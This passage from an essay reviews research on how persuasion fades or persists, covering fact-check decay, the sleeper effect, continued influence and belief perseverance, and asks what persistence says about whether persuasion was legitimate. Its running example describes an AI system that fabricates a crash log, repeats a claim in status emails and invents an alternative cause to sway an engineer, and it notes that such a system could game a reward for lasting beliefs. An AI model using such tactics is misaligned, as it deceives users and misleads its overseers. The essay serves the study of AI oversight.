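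Later messages can also interfere with earlier ones. The climate experiment provides the most direct evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned some people to read sceptical opinion pieces after the science coverage. Carey, Nyhan and their colleagues think that the volume of COVID-19 news may similarly have overwhelmed their fact-checks. Lin and colleagues asked people how closely they had followed election news, and found no clear evidence that this affected the persistence of candidate preferences. They estimated that the coefficient fell by 0.003 for each point on a 100-point attention scale. Across the whole scale, that would be a fall of 0.3, nearly the entire effect that remained, but the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish this from zero.

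Even people who never read a counterargument return to the friends and websites that produced their old opinion. The engineer opens tutorials that use the library with no warning about it, and sees other companies adopt it. Nyhan told Dartmouth that without repeated debunking people "will tend to revert back toward the level of belief that they had before", as one would expect if their surroundings had been sustaining the old belief.

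None of these processes depends on whether the original persuasion was legitimate. The engineer may even remember a fabricated load test better than a real one, because whoever invents evidence can make it simple and vivid. The people around her reinforce whatever most of them already think, which helps a popular falsehood outlast an unpopular truth.

Interference can also be a good sign. If the engineer gives up her belief because the library's maintainers have published a sound rebuttal, her belief has faded because she responded to reasons. People in the climate experiment likewise changed their views because they had read an opposing argument, though they moved away from the scientific consensus.

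### Reminders and repetition

If forgetting causes much of the decay, reminders should slow it down. Maertens and colleagues found that refreshing people's memory of the lesson with short "booster" sessions made its protection last longer.

The results of repeating the COVID-19 fact-checks are less encouraging. Some participants read the same four articles in both the second and third surveys. The second reading lowered their belief in the false claims again, but the researchers found no sign that the first reading had made it more effective. In an exploratory analysis of another American survey seven months later, they found no consistent sign that the effect had persisted in any group. Repeating a fact-check therefore seems to renew its effect for a while but not to make it last. The boosters in the inoculation experiments may have worked better because they specifically targeted memory,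 or because those experiments did not take place amid so much competing news.

In either case, repetition can sustain a belief without improving the reasons for it. Imagine the AI system adds a line to its weekly status email: "Reminder: the encryption library leaks key material under load." The line contains no new evidence. After a month of these emails, the engineer is more likely to remember the claim and say she believes it. The reminder would work just as well if the original crash log were fabricated. It might even work on someone who never read the log, because repeated statements become familiar and people tend to take familiarity as a sign of truth.

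Reminders are not manipulative in themselves. A doctor who explains at each visit why a patient should finish her antibiotics is helping her, and restating the reasons gives her another chance to examine them. But an overseer who finds that a belief has lasted needs to know how often the engineer has heard the claim since. If developers reward an AI system for producing beliefs that last, frequent reminders are probably an easier way to earn the reward than better evidence.

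### Fading as evidence against legitimacy

Suppose that after a month the engineer no longer believes the library leaks. An overseer might suspect that the system had flattered her or worn her down in the first place. The fact-check results show why this would usually be a weak inference. The likelihood ratio for a belief that fades is

$$\frac{P(\text{fades}\mid\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{fades}\mid\text{illegitimate})}\;\geq\;P(\text{fades}\mid\text{legitimate}),$$

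because the probability in the denominator can't be more than 1. Say that only 10% of legitimate changes last in some setting, so 90% of them fade. The ratio then can't be lower than 0.9, even if every illegitimate change fades. An overseer who began at 50% could go down only to about 47%. If some illegitimate changes last too, she should lower her confidence by less than that, or not at all.

Fading would mean more in a setting where nearly all legitimate changes last, as may be true of the conspiracy dialogues.

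Even where most belief changes fade, one that lasts can help show whether the persuasion was legitimate, depending on how often changes produced by illegitimate persuasion last. Studies of accurate messages can't measure that rate, and the political chatbot studies are hard to use for estimating it because of how they mix accurate and inaccurate claims.

Treating faded beliefs as suspect would also cast doubt on some of the most valuable information an AI system could give the engineer, such as a true report that a library everyone trusts is unsafe. Her surroundings push hardest against surprising claims like this one, so her belief in it is among the most likely to have faded by the time anyone asks her again.

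## The sleeper effect: messages that gain influence once their source is forgotten

A message can gain influence when people forget why they distrusted it. This is a problem for the argument that legitimate persuasion lasts longer, which assumes that illegitimate influence depends on things that fade, such as flattery or social pressure. Suppose the engineer reads the report on the encryption library, follows its explanation of the leak, and then finds a note from her manager on the last page, warning that this AI system invented evidence in two earlier reports. She sets the report aside. A month later she remembers the explanation but not the note, and when her colleague asks about the library, she tells him that it leaks.

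Psychologists call information like the manager's note a *discounting cue*. A *sleeper effect* is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people first discounted. After a month, the engineer still remembers the claim but is no longer cautious about it. A follow-up would record a belief she would probably have rejected if she had remembered everything she knew.

### From army films to source reminders

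The idea comes from Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), who surveyed American soldiers during the Second World War either five days or nine weeks after showing them a propaganda film from the Army's *Why We Fight* series. On some questions, the difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Of the four explanations they considered, the one that caught on was that soldiers were suspicious of the motives behind the film at first, but forgot where the information came from sooner than they forgot the information itself.

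The film study did not compare a trusted source with a distrusted one, so it couldn't show that distrust contributed to the delay. Hovland and Weiss (1951) made that comparison by giving people the same articles, on subjects such as antihistamines and atomic submarines, under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but their influence declined, while the influence of the distrusted ones held steady or rose slightly. Most participants could still recall the source at the follow-up, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had stopped connecting the source with the message rather than forgotten it.

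Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this by reminding some participants of the source just before asking for their opinion again. If people still know that a source is untrustworthy but have stopped thinking about it, a reminder should bring back their distrust. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled this and many later experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004). They estimated that agreement with the untrustworthy source fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among people who didn't. The 95% intervals for both figures include zero, as does a rough interval for the 0.32 difference between them (−0.14 to 0.78). The difference is in the direction Kelman and Hovland expected, but it is weak evidence.

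If reminders work this way, the wording of a follow-up question matters. An overseer could ask the engineer, "Do you still think the library leaks?" or "Do you still think the library leaks, given that the report came from a system that has invented evidence before?" If she says yes to the first question but hesitates over the second, her belief persisted partly because she had lost track of its source.

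### Absolute and relative sleeper effects

Researchers use "sleeper effect" for two patterns that mean quite different things. In this invented example, the numbers are the points by which a message moves people's opinions, compared with a control group that never saw it:

| | Straight afterwards | A month later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a discounting cue | +2 | +5 | +3 |
| Message alone | +8 | +5 | −3 |

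The message with the cue has gained influence, which makes this an *absolute* sleeper effect. Its retention ratio is 5/2, or 250%, compared with 5/8, or about 63%, for the message alone. An overseer who treated the ratio as a sign of legitimacy would score the message that people had a reason to distrust much higher.

Now suppose the message with the cue goes from +2 to +1, while the message alone still goes from +8 to +5. Neither message gains influence over the month, but the one with the cue loses only one point while the other loses three, which is called a *relative* sleeper effect.

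A relative effect is much less surprising, because a message that changed attitudes only slightly has little influence left to fade. If every influence fades by half in a month, a shift of 8 points drops to 4 and a shift of 2 drops to 1. The smaller shift has lost less, so this counts as a relative effect even if nobody forgets the source or remembers the message better than the warning.

A rise in agreement isn't always an absolute effect either. If a message backfires, people at first agree with it less than the control group does. Agreement then rises if they drift back to their old opinion, even though the message hasn't persuaded anybody.

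### Dissociation and differential decay

In Hovland and Weiss's explanation, which became known as *dissociation*, people store the message and the discounting cue together, and the link between them weakens with time. The engineer could still recall her manager's note if asked, but it no longer comes to mind when she thinks about the library.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, proposed *differential decay* instead. They treat the message and the cue as two separate communications that push opinion in opposite directions, each fading at its own rate:

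$$\text{total influence} = \text{push of the message} - \text{pull of the cue}.$$

In the invented example, the message starts with a push of 8 and the cue with an opposing pull of 6, so their total influence is +2. A month later, the push has faded to 5 and the pull to 0, so the total is +5. If the pull had faded only to 4, the total would have been +1 and the sleeper effect merely relative. Total influence therefore rises only when the cue loses more points than the message does. It can't exceed the influence of the message alone unless the cue begins to help the message.

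The two accounts differ on whether the timing of the warning matters. If the link in memory between the message and the warning weakens, a sleeper effect should occur whether the warning comes before or after the message. Differential decay predicts the effect mainly when the warning comes afterwards. Pratkanis and colleagues based this prediction on earlier research in which people heard two opposing messages in quick succession, and the influence of the second faded faster. They also expected people who were warned first to argue with the message as they read it, so that their doubts would become part of what they remembered.

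### Does the effect exist?

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, estimated from their own bookshelves that about 75% of recent social psychology textbooks treated the sleeper effect as established. They had wanted to use the effect to study something else, but couldn't produce it.

Seven versions of the experiment produced usable data from 656 people. Participants watched a videotaped argument against penicillin or routine medical check-ups, or in favour of huge doses of vitamin C. In some versions, the untrustworthy source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In others, participants learned that the content was not necessarily factual. Ten to fourteen days later, agreement with the arguments had hardly changed. The experiments were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. In one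 version with the vitamin C argument, agreement rose, but only because the argument had initially lowered it.

Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier literature. The 1949 result came from a subset of the survey questions, and the researchers had given no rule for predicting which questions would show it. Gillig and Greenwald knew of no later study that had found a statistically significant rise in the influence of a message from a distrusted source. Researchers had found only a relative effect, in which messages from trusted sources lost influence and those from distrusted sources didn't.

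Gruder and colleagues (1978) replied that most experiments had not met the conditions the effect requires. The message has to be persuasive by itself, and the cue that discredits it has to cancel its influence completely. People must then stop associating the two while the message can still persuade them. In their experiments, the effect appeared when these conditions held and not otherwise. It appeared for an article against the four-day working week, but not for one against letting drivers turn at a red light.

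Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find conditions that reliably produce a sleeper effect. The first 16 used short messages on a computer, with delays of minutes. Only 5 of their 26 tests showed a significant sleeper effect, and in 4 of those the cue came after the message. Several early successes failed to replicate, one in a nearly exact repeat of the original experiment.

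The last experiment ran for six weeks and produced a much larger effect. Students read a long article against the four-day week, reading each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. Some then read an editor's note saying that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Right afterwards, these students agreed with the article about as much as students who had never seen it. Six weeks later, in a telephone survey that seemed unrelated, they agreed with it significantly more. Among students who read the note before the article, the article had a moderate influence that faded slightly, so there was no sleeper effect. Only 8.4% of those interviewed could correctly recall what the note said.

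From these results and those of Gruder and colleagues, they developed a procedure for producing the effect. People note the important arguments, receive the cue immediately afterwards, and rate the source's trustworthiness before giving their opinion. That timing matters is evidence against simple dissociation, although its defenders could reply that a late cue is easier to separate from the message.

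The effect takes this much work to produce, so it is fair to ask how much it proves. The same four researchers had already used its history as a warning in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986). They described how researchers can keep revising a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts, and then claim that the result is more general than it is. A specific procedure that works is evidence that a sleeper effect can happen, but it doesn't show how often people outside laboratories meet the right conditions.

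### How large is it?

Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis covers 72 datasets from 24 reports, with an average delay of a little over two weeks. Among people who received a discounting cue, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount in the control groups, who saw no message, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect. There was a clear relative effect, because agreement with trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

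The average combines experiments with very different results. When the cue came before the message, agreement barely changed, however much people knew or cared about the topic. When it came afterwards, and people had read the message repeatedly, knew the subject well or had a personal stake in it, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations (interval 0.15 to 0.36). That is about 0.17 more than the rise of 0.08 in the control groups, or about 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

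The effect was also larger when people remembered less about the cue, though only 11 of the 72 data sets could be used to check this. The type of cue may matter too. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer stating that the message was false or unreliable, but by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Some of that difference is probably due to timing, because the disclaimers always came last. When untrustworthy sources also came last, agreement rose by 0.09, with an interval that includes zero.

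These results are a problem for the argument from persistence, and the problem has little to do with carelessness. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes last longer when people think hard about a message, and the meta-analysis suggests that hard thinking also allows a discredited message to recover its influence. Someone who skimmed the article on the four-day week would have little of it left to remember once she forgot the editor's note.

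The argument from persistence needs illegitimate influence to fade faster than legitimate influence. If distrusted sources stand in for illegitimate influence, the average result is in the opposite direction. Compared with control groups, people who received a discounting cue agreed with the message more, by 0.19 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.30 at the follow-up. The two figures come from partly different experiments and their intervals overlap, so they don't establish a rise, but they make it unlikely that most of the influence had gone. A defender of the argument can reply that a small effect under special conditions is no reason to abandon a general rule. That is a good reply to anyone who claims that distrusted messages usually grow stronger, but it doesn't show that their influence fades faster.

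But a distrusted source is an imperfect stand-in for a dishonest argument. In a typical experiment, both groups read the same text and only the information about its source differed. The experiments therefore compare trusted sources with distrusted ones, and provide little evidence about how long the effects of honest and dishonest arguments last.

### Warnings about AI and biased sources

A label that identifies a text as the work of an AI, or a warning that a chatbot is politically biased, can act as a discounting cue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph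 of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who reversed their view altogether was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one.

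DiGiuseppe and Robison took these measurements right after the conversation, so we can only infer from the older experiments what the warned group would think a month later. Those experiments give two reasons to doubt that its opinions would move further towards the economists' view. The warning came first, an order that rarely produces a sleeper effect. The participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more, much as the differential decay account would predict, so their objections may have become part of what they remember.

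The second reason is that even if people forgot the warning completely, their opinions could only catch up with those of people who never saw it. The warned group's initial change was 0.86, about 72% of the unwarned group's 1.20, so it could grow only if the unwarned group kept more than 72% of its own change. Among AI conversations with a published retention ratio, only those about conspiracy theories have clearly produced changes that lasted that well. A relative effect is easier to imagine, because both groups might slip back towards the misconception until they held the same opinion.

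A warning about a source probably has a less lasting effect when it comes after the message. *The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests that people who learn early that a source is unreliable can take this into account as they build a mental picture of the event. If they learn it late, they keep it as a separate memory, which affects their judgement only while they still connect it to that picture. If this explanation is right, a label at the foot of an AI-written article gives weaker long-term protection than the same label at the top.

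*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the sleeper effect to "disputed" tags on false news stories, and its subtitle gives the result as "fake news warnings help briefly, but bias returns with time". One concern is that readers may see the same story again without its tag. Partisan bias could also return for reasons other than a sleeper effect, since people have an ongoing motive to believe stories that suit their side.

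AI oversight could easily recreate the conditions for a sleeper effect by accident. Suppose a reviewer reads a system's report closely and marks its main arguments. At the end she finds a summary of the system's past errors, and a form then asks her to rate the system's reliability before she records her verdict. She might reject the report that day for good reasons and half believe it six weeks later. No experiment described here tested this situation, but it would take little effort to put the summary first and repeat it at any follow-up.

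But discounting a message isn't always right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings made people resist arguments that were probably sound. If some of them had adopted the economists' view a month later, after the warning had worn off, their beliefs would have improved. Someone who rejects a good argument only because it came from an untrustworthy source makes a mistake, and forgetting the source might correct it.

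Whether the delayed belief is well founded depends on what people have to take on trust from the message. The AI system explains that the library reuses memory before wiping it, and the engineer can check this in the code whatever she thinks of the system. But her only evidence that the crash happened is the system's crash log, and her manager's note is an excellent reason not to trust it. If she checks the code a month later and finds the fault, her belief is well founded even though she once dismissed the report. If she simply remembers that there was a crash, she is relying on evidence she had good reason to reject. She would answer the follow-up question the same way in both cases.

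## False information that keeps its influence after correction

In the sleeper effect, people forget why they distrusted a message. False information can also keep influencing people who remember the correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a related effect, *belief perseverance*, people keep a belief after learning that all the evidence for it was worthless.

Suppose that three days after its report, the AI system tells the engineer that the crash log came from a different product and that it has no other evidence of a leak. She accepts this. A month later, a customer complains that a stranger has read his messages, and the first thing she suspects is the encryption library. She would not have suspected it before the report, so the report still influences her even though she knows its evidence was worthless.

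The argument from persistence rests on the assumption that beliefs last because of the reasons for them. Researchers studying these two effects test that assumption by taking the reasons away and measuring how much of the belief remains.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment comes from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeats it in French and describes the procedure in detail. Participants read 15 short messages, one at a time, about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. The sixth message says that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders had been in the closet. In the thirteenth, a police investigator reports that the closet had actually been empty. A control group reads almost the same story but learns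 at the sixth message that the closet was empty, and never hears about paint or gas.

Everyone then answers some questions that test memory, such as what business the firm was in, and others that ask for an inference, such as where the explosions probably happened. Someone who has completely given up the claim about paint and gas should rely on it no more than the control group does. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, people who had read the claim and its correction referred to the claim far more often than the control group did, although both groups remembered the story about equally well. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

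Laurent and colleagues found a smaller effect among 44 online participants, who divided ten points among four answers to each of six inference questions. One answer to each question relied on the paint and gas. The misled group gave those answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 available points, and the control group gave them 15.8. Spreading the points evenly would have given them 15. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues report that their sample could reliably detect an effect of 0.40, but by the usual formula, two groups of this size could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.9 or larger. Experiments this small often overstate the size of an effect when they find a significant difference.

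It is also unclear how many of the participants who relied on the paint and gas had noticed the correction. The groups had similar total scores on eight memory questions, but only two of those questions concerned the messages that differed. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) provides better evidence on this point. It reports that the continued influence effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well. Its researchers also warned some participants about the effect in detail before they read anything, which reduced their reliance on the withdrawn claim but didn't eliminate it.

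The choice of control group is another complication. Laurent and colleagues describe online experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) in which the control group also read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, and relied on the paint and gas as much as the misled group did. Perhaps merely mentioning a possible cause makes people think of it, whether or not they ever believed it. Or perhaps the correction worked completely. Laurent and colleagues suggest that it worked better because participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message.

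### Gaps in the story and failures of memory

In the 1994 experiments, people who received an immediate correction made as many inferences from the false claim as people who received it later. This suggests that continued influence is not only an editing problem, as researchers once thought. On that view, which Johnson and Seifert describe in *Memory and Discredited Information*, people draw conclusions from a false claim before anyone corrects it, and afterwards fail to find and change them all. If that were the whole explanation, an immediate correction would work better, because people would have drawn fewer conclusions by then.

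According to *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), two other explanations now dominate. In the *model-updating* account, people build a mental model of an event as they read, including what caused what. The paint and gas explain why a small electrical fault led to explosions, and the correction removes that explanation without replacing it. People prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap, so they keep using the paint and gas to explain the explosions.

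On the *selective retrieval* account, the false claim and the correction are both in memory. A question about explosions automatically brings the gas cylinders to mind, and people have to recall the correction to suppress the thought. If they don't recall it, or recall it too weakly, they rely on the claim. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people believed false information less when they remembered the correction, and reminders of it made their beliefs more accurate. This account can also explain why someone who passes a memory test for the correction still relies on the claim. In the French experiment, the inference questions came first, so a participant might not have thought of the correction while answering them, but recalled it a few minutes later when asked about it.

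Both accounts predict that supplying another cause will help, but for different reasons. On the model-updating account, the new cause must explain the same events. Readers who learn that an arsonist used petrol no longer need the paint and gas to explain the explosions. Learning that the closet contained brooms would not help them, however well they remembered it. On the retrieval account, another cause helps because it gives people something else to recall, so it should stop helping once they forget it. Repeating the original correction should also help on this account, even though it doesn't explain the explosions.

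Johnson and Seifert found that an alternative explanation could reduce the effect when it replaced the causal structure the false claim had provided. Laurent and colleagues report that Ecker and colleagues reduced the effect by repeating the correction. Both accounts therefore have some support, and both may be right. The clearest evidence for the model-updating account is an earlier experiment in which Johnson and Seifert varied the role that the same information played in a story. People kept using discredited information when it had explained the event, but not when the story had mentioned it only in passing. A general failure to recall corrections wouldn't easily explain that difference.

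If the gap explanation is right, the AI system could correct its mistake more effectively by telling the engineer what caused the crashes, such as a faulty network card. But on this explanation, the replacement doesn't have to be true. A dishonest system could invent a network fault to talk her out of a *correct* belief that the library leaks, and a coherent false story might work better than admitting that nobody knows the cause.

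### How much influence remains

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05 in magnitude, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). This is far smaller than the effect in either version of the warehouse experiment. However, the average may combine corrections that left much of the influence in place with others that pushed belief below where it would have been without the false claim.

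Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times before the correction, or when time had passed between the claim and the correction. An overseer who discovers a fabricated log weeks after the engineer read it, and after several reminder emails, would therefore be correcting it when corrections tend to work less well.

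Whether a correction *reduces* an influence or *eliminates* it can make a big difference to how researchers describe it. Imagine that people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who never met the claim average 20, those who met it without a correction average 60, and those who met both average 40:

$$\underbrace{60-40}_{\text{influence removed}}=20,\qquad \underbrace{40-20}_{\text{influence left}}=20.$$

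The correction has halved the influence. It would have eliminated it only if the corrected group had averaged 20.

In a 2023 meta-analysis of corrections to false scientific claims, Chan and Albarracín counted the influence that corrections removed as positive and the influence they left as negative, then pooled the two. By that method, the invented example scores zero. The pooled effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the calculation mixes two different kinds of effect. The research-methods blog Data Colada compares the method to averaging the five pounds someone lost on a diet with the five more she had hoped to lose, and concluding that the diet did nothing.

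In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never claimed that corrections had no effect. By "debunking" they meant showing people that a claim is false, which takes more than lowering their belief in it. They estimate that corrections alone reduce belief in false scientific claims by 0.39 standard deviations (interval 0.28 to 0.50).

Chan and Albarracin also defend pooling because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects and each effect showed signs of publication bias. Studies of correction seem to go unpublished when the correction fails, and studies of persistence when little influence persists. When they combined the two sets of results, the signs of bias largely disappeared. But opposite biases can cancel out in a graph while both remain in the data. If both are real, the published literature exaggerates both how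 well corrections work and how much influence survives them.

How much influence remains may also depend on what researchers measure. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that corrections can debunk a false claim but often have little effect on attitudes and intentions. The engineer might agree that the log was worthless but still feel uneasy about the library and choose a different one for her next project. However, *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found only mixed evidence that retracted claims about a person continue to affect what people think of that person.

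Most of these experiments end within an hour, so they measure how people respond to a correction more directly than whether the false claim's influence lasts for weeks. After a month, people may have forgotten both the false claim and the correction. The correction's effect can also fade first, as it did with the COVID-19 fact-checks, and the false claim would then regain some of its influence.

### Keeping a belief after the evidence is gone

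The warehouse story contains conflicting reports, whereas in experiments on belief perseverance, the people who supplied the evidence admit they made it up.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers told some students that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Later the researchers explained that they had chosen these results in advance and at random. The students understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher and expected to do better on future tests than those told they had done badly.

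In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues had other students watch both the false feedback and the explanation. These observers also kept much of their first impression of the person taking the test. Their own self-image didn't depend on the result, so wanting to think well of oneself can't be the only reason the impressions lasted.

Ross and colleagues report that students generally gave up their false views of themselves when the debriefing also described belief perseverance and discussed how it might be affecting them. A belief that survives one correction may therefore change after a better correction, so a single failure is weak evidence that the belief is unresponsive to reasons.

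#### The firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, suspected that people hold on to discredited beliefs because they have explained them to themselves. They gave Stanford students case studies of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones.

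In the first experiment, every student explained the relationship in writing. Those who had read about a daring success typically described a man who risks his life to save people from a burning building while a cautious colleague stands by. Those who had read the opposite described a man who weighs the dangers before acting, and a reckless colleague who endangers everyone. The researchers then told most of the students that the case studies were fictitious and that they did not know the true relationship themselves. These students still believed in whichever relationship they had read about. Those who had written down a general principle held the belief more firmly than those who had only restated the details of the two cases.

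In the second experiment, the researchers asked only some of the students for an explanation. Half the students had read one case study and half had read an opposite one. The table shows how far apart the two halves ended up on three measures. The percentages compare each gap with the gap among students who never learned that the cases were fictitious.

| Measure | Never told | Told, after writing an explanation | Told, with no explanation |
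|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated link between risk-taking and success | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| Predicted answers to new test questions | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |
| Predicted success of four new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

Two fictitious cases were enough to create a large difference of opinion, and much of it remained after people learned the cases were fictitious. Writing an explanation significantly increased the remaining difference on a combined score, but not on the first measure alone.

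These percentages are rough because each group contained only 20 people. Every student who wrote an explanation was also debriefed, so the experiment can't show whether explaining made the belief harder to dislodge or just made it stronger to begin with. If explaining strengthened the belief, the true share that survived among these students would be lower than the table suggests.

This is a serious problem for the argument from persistence. Plato thought that a true opinion is tied down by an explanation of why it is true. The students had explanations, which probably did help to tie their opinions down, but half of them had explained the opposite opinion. Their explanations drew on what they already knew about fires, courage and recklessness, so the explanations remained plausible when the case studies turned out to be fiction. The engineer could also find the story about reused memory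 convincing long after she has learned that the crash log was worthless, because software does sometimes reuse memory carelessly.

A defender of the argument might reply that the students had gained a real reason, and Anderson and colleagues concede something like this. A worthless case study can lead someone to notice a causal mechanism she had overlooked or to remember other evidence, which may make it reasonable to keep some of her new belief. But a student who had noticed only the advantages of courage had a one-sided argument, and different case studies would have led her just as easily to the opposite one. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking people to explain the opposite relationship as well, which might weaken the effect.

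The experiment shows that a satisfying explanation, which the argument treats as a mark of good reasons, can make a belief last when there are no good reasons for it. It doesn't show that explanations make false beliefs last longer than true ones, because all of the students read fictitious evidence and there was no comparison group whose belief rested on good evidence.

### When the correction is doubtful

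It would be easy to conclude that people who keep using corrected information are irrational. But someone who hears a claim and then a denial has two conflicting reports, and the later one isn't always the better one. If the reports are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{odds after both}=\text{starting odds}\times\frac{\text{strength of the claim}}{\text{strength of the denial}}.$$

The strength of the claim is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the speaker is to report paint in the closet if there was paint than if there wasn't. The strength of the denial is likewise how many times more likely the second speaker is to deny there was paint if there was none than if there was some.

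Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the closet contained paint, which is odds of 1 to 4. A claim that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the chance to 50%, and an equally strong denial brings it back to 20%. If the denial only halves the odds, she should end up at 33%. A researcher who compared her with the control group would then see continued influence, even though she had made no mistake. If the denial comes from an investigator who opened the closet, and it divides the odds by 20, she should drop to about 5%, below where she started.

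Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that much continued influence may be rational for reasons like these. They add that a denial is rarely independent of the claim, because the person who issues it usually knows what was said before. If a newspaper withdraws a story because of a lawyer's letter, for instance, the withdrawal is weaker evidence that the story was false.

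In a conference paper, Madsen and colleagues tested this on 101 people. Participants estimated how reliable various sources were and how likely each was to make a false report under different conditions. They then read short news items, such as a police officer's report on the cause of a road accident. For some participants, the same source later retracted the claim, and for others a different source did. The researchers put the participants' own estimates into a Bayesian model. After the retraction, the model's probability for the original claim stayed above its starting level, while its estimate of the sources' reliability fell.

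Participants' responses partly matched the model. They rated the sources as less reliable after a contradiction. They also agreed more than a control group did with statements that relied on the withdrawn claim, which is the usual continued influence effect. But when the researchers asked directly how likely the claim was to be true, participants who had read the retraction gave lower estimates than the control group, whereas under the model they should still have believed it to some extent.

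The 2020 article reports that many of its 101 participants accepted the assumptions that would make continued influence rational, but very few carried out the complicated update the model requires. People may therefore have reached a defensible answer without reasoning their way to it, which makes the defence of continued influence as rational weaker than it first appears.

The difference between the two measures also affects what follow-up questions can detect. If the overseer asks the engineer, "Do you still think the library leaks?", she may sincerely answer no. Asking her what caused the customer's problem might still reveal the false claim's influence.

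#### Which experiments the defence covers

If continued influence is rational, it should depend on whom people have reason to trust, and there is some evidence that it does. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) argues that the effect is rational when the person who retracts a claim is less credible than the one who made it, and reports that relative credibility does affect it. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that false claims from credible sources are harder to correct also fits this view. They also found that corrections work better when they come from the original source, which fits if people assume that nobody withdraws their own claim without a good reason.

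Some of their other findings don't fit as well. Hearing the same source repeat a claim three times gives a person no more evidence than hearing it once, and a correction isn't less reliable just because it arrives late. If repetition and delay weaken corrections in such cases, memory is a more likely explanation. In some experiments, false information also continued to influence participants even though they rated the retraction as highly credible.

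The warehouse experiment is a borderline case. The investigator is credible and his correction is clear, but he has already been wrong about the closet once, so a reader might reasonably keep a little doubt. That doubt would not easily justify a difference as large as the 1.5 standard deviations in the original experiment.

The defence doesn't apply to the suicide notes or the firefighters. The researchers had invented the evidence, so they were as well placed as anyone to say it was worthless. Participants might reasonably distrust people who had just admitted deceiving them, but that would be a poor reason to keep believing the original deception. Anderson and colleagues interviewed their students afterwards and found that all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none suspected it was untrue. The students thought that the relationship they had read about was correct and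 that the fictitious cases had little to do with it. One told the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

### Harman on forgotten evidence

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended keeping beliefs after forgetting the evidence for them. People can't store the evidence for everything they learn. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember where they learned it. If they had to drop every belief whose original justification they couldn't recall, they would lose most of what they know. Harman therefore proposed the weaker rule that people should give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were no good.

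By this rule, the engineer may reasonably keep believing that the library leaks after she forgets the crash log, as long as she has no reason to think anything was wrong with the log. If she learns that the log came from a different product and realises that her belief depended on it, she should give up the belief.

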